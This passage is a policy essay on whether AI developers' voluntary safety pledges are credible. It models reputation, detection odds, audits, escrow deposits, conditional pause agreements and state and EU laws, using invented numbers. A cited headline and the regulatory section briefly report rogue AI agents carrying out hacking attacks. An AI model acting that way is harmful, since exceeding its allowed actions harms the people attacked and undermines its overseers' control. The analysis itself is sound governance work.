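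Anthropic apparently thinks personal reputation matters to its business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks the company listed for investors include one about the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is weak evidence, because companies selling shares list almost every risk they can think of. OpenAI's withdrawal of its restrictive employment terms is better evidence that staff have power, but those terms threatened the employees' own money. Nobody has shown that a developer kept an expensive safety pledge because its staff would otherwise have left.

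A researcher who objects to a broken pledge may still stay because they expect a replacement to care less. If enough researchers reason this way, the developer risks little by breaking a pledge, even when its staff are deeply unhappy.

Employees' power to hold a developer to its pledges may also shrink. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI systems to build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). If this works, a developer will need fewer human researchers to make progress, and resignations will harm it less. The employees most likely to object to a broken pledge would then lose their leverage at about the time pledges matter most.

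### Do regulators remember?

A regulator that feels misled can investigate a developer more often, demand more documents and give it less benefit of the doubt. A developer deciding whether to break a promise will also consider fines and legal restrictions, although these aren't reputational penalties.

Regulators have reacted to OpenAI's conduct in 2026. California opened an investigation, issued a subpoena that also covered other incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and then sued. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). California's attorney general blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California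 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), which suggests that he will be slow to accept further assurances.

But these officials acted after an attack, and might have ignored the same broken promises if nobody had been harmed. If lawmakers respond with new rules, those rules will probably apply to every large developer. The developer that broke its word would share the burden with its rivals, so the threat of regulation restrains each developer less than it would restrain a company with no rivals.

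### What a lead over rivals is worth

The gain from a breach, g, includes any lead over rivals that a developer gains or keeps by breaking its pledge. A developer gains almost nothing by skipping an annual report it promised to publish. But if it promised to pause development, it could lose its lead by doing so.

Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up work on the next, would make a lead more valuable, because a developer that stopped for three months could fall more than three months behind. Thezvi reports that Anthropic claims in its S-1 that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. A developer that had promised to test every model thoroughly before using it would then have the most to lose by keeping its promise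 when testing mattered most.

A developer that paused training would also still have to pay for computing capacity. Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of it over the next decade, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to The New Republic. That averages $47.5 billion a year. Thezvi puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic could still use this capacity to serve customers during a pause, but it planned its purchases expecting to keep growing.

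### If the race may soon be over

A developer might expect one company to pull so far ahead that the others can't catch up. The winner might then not need anyone's trust, and the losers might have little business left to protect. In either case, the developer would no longer make money from a good reputation.

In the third row of the table, the developer sees a one in three chance each year that the race will end, which lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Losing half its business would still be a disaster in any given year, but the developer doesn't expect many such years. The pledge fails even though its wording, the customers and the chance of detection are the same.

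Nobody knows when the AI race will end, or whether it will, so trust in developers' pledges need not break down completely the way it did for the seller who planned to retire after her tenth order.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers expect a long future. Anthropic has signed contracts for a decade of computing capacity, and estimates of its value at the share sale ran from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Investors would hardly pay that much for a company they expected to stop making profits in three years. Thezvi also concludes that the founders will be able to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, so the people who make a promise now may still be in charge when it has to be kept.

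Rapid growth also makes a pledge more reliable, but in the third row of the table the rents would have to grow by about 32 percent a year forever for the pledge to hold. A company may grow much faster than that for a few years, but no company can do it forever. And if investors expect huge profits because they think the company will win the race, a high share price is not evidence that it will still need to be trusted after it wins.

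### Making a breach easier to see

A breach is easier to detect when the pledge has exact wording and a deadline. If a developer promises to publish the results of four named tests before each release, for example, anyone can see on release day whether it has done so.

Outside auditors can check promises that the public can't. If the developer in the first row of the table faced only a 20 percent chance of detection, its expected loss would be 18, too little to hold it to the pledge. An audit that restored the chance to 80 percent would raise the expected loss to 72. The audit has to cover what the developer promised, and the auditor has to be free to publish bad news. An auditor that needs the developer's permission to return the next year has a reason to soften its findings.

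Whistleblowers can reveal a breach between audits, or one the developer has hidden from its auditor. Anthropic gives employees an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety policy, according to a page on its website last updated in July 2026. The channel may help managers who want to keep the company's promises, but it is much less useful if the managers themselves decided to break them, because reports go only to the company.

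Legal protection makes it less risky for employees to speak up. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents (Jones Day, *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*, 2025). An employee who suffers retaliation can sue (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). But an engineer who notices a problem while working on something else may not qualify for protection. The law also offers no reward like the one for exposing fraud against the US government, and an AI researcher who leaves a job on bad terms may give up a lot of money.

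### Putting money at stake

A developer can also make a breach expensive by depositing money with an independent trustee and agreeing to forfeit the money if it breaks the pledge. The deposit serves the same purpose as the signs and fittings in Klein and Leffler's theory.

In the second row of the table, the expected loss of 7.2 is 22.8 less than the gain from the breach. Since the chance of detection is 0.8, the developer would have to deposit at least 28.5 to close the gap, which is nearly as much as it would gain from the breach. A small deposit would therefore do little to deter it, and a developer that wants to stay free to break its pledge will refuse to make a large one.

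A deposit also requires someone to judge whether the developer broke its pledge. If the pledge is to pause when a model becomes "too dangerous," the developer and its critics will disagree about whether that has happened, and the trustee will have to decide whether to hand over billions of dollars. A critic who would receive the money has a reason to claim a breach, so it would be better to send it to a charity that has no say in the decision. Deposits are better suited to promises with a plain yes or no answer, such as whether the developer published a report by June 30.

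Executives could also agree to lose part of their pay, which might affect them more than a much larger loss to the company.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer may refuse to pause alone but be willing to pause if its rivals do. According to thezvi, this is roughly Anthropic's position in the S-1. The company will let in outside evaluators on its own, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. This difference makes sense because a developer can let in evaluators without losing its lead, so it doesn't need its rivals to do the same.

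A conditional pledge removes a developer's fear of being the only one to stop. It also limits what a developer can gain by cheating, since its rivals will start training again once they find out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer gains 5 for each month it secretly trains while the others are paused. It gains 5 if they notice after one month and 30 if they take six. A developer with only 7.2 of other business to lose would keep the agreement if it expected to be caught after one month but break it if it expected to have six, so the agreement's reliability depends on how quickly rivals can detect secret training.

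AI developers would find it difficult to check whether their rivals were keeping a pledge to pause training. Much of AI development takes place on computers that rivals can't inspect, and a developer may not be able to prove that it isn't training a model without revealing valuable secrets. Independent evaluators at each company could help if they were allowed to tell the other companies only whether that company was keeping its pledge.

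False alarms can also end a pause. Suppose six developers agree to pause for as long as all the others do, and in any month each has an independent 5 percent chance of looking as if it has resumed training when it hasn't. Even if nobody cheats, the chance that the pause lasts six months is about 16 percent. The developers could agree to investigate before reacting, but the delay would give a real cheat more time. A developer that wants to end the pause can also claim to suspect a rival, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the suspicion is sincere.

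An agreement also has to include every developer close enough to the lead to take advantage of the others' restraint. Forlini reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for government support in coordinating an international treaty with China to slow development. Governments can demand access and punish cheats in ways companies can't, though they would have the same problem checking on each other.

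### When breaking a promise becomes deception

A voluntary statement can have some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that falsely advertises that outsiders test every model can be liable even though no law required the tests.

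The FTC's rule against deception does not cover every broken pledge. A company that sincerely promises to pause, changes its mind two years later and announces the change may never have deceived anyone. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or left it on its website after abandoning it. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is harder for a pledge to prevent a global catastrophe than for one about customers' data.

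The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law, and his complaint also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

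### When keeping a promise becomes a duty

SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The law also bans certain false or misleading statements, so the state doesn't have to find a customer who was deceived. Lawmakers exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

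The table gives the status of the main laws in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rules on deception | In force | Usually an order first, then fines for violating it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
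| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | In force for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90% and limited the strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and the state's attorney general can sue over false statements or missing reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

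Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an outside check. Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer is following its framework, with an exception for statements made in good faith. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the audit results must be public. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so members of the public who relied on a pledge couldn't sue under it.

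The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The code commits developers of the most capable models to writing and implementing a safety framework. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, while one that doesn't sign must show this another way. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine these developers began on August 2, 2026.

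### What these laws leave to the developer

The state penalties are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum is far higher, at $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. A fine that size might persuade a developer to run an expensive test, but perhaps not to pause for a year.

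State laws may do more to increase the chance that a breach is detected than to increase its consequences. They require developers to put a framework in writing, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, give an auditor access to their records. SB 53 also makes it harder to drop a promise silently, because a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

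But developers still write their own promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague or modest ones, and an auditor who checks it against a weak framework will find that it complies.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises separate from the document they write to comply with the law. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and similar laws, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Anyone relying on a pledge should therefore check which document contains it. Breaking a promise in the legal framework can lead to a penalty, while a promise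 in the voluntary policy may be backed only by reputation and the rules on deception.

The Midas Project's complaint about the missing risk ratings would be an early test of SB 53 because it alleges that OpenAI ignored its own legal framework. The first page of the attorney general's November lawsuit cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53.

Congress could still replace the state laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). If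 Congress replaces the state laws, Illinois's audits might never be tested.

However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November and that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. As of December 2, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that state lawmakers, the technology industry and privacy advocates still disagreed about how much state law a federal law should replace.
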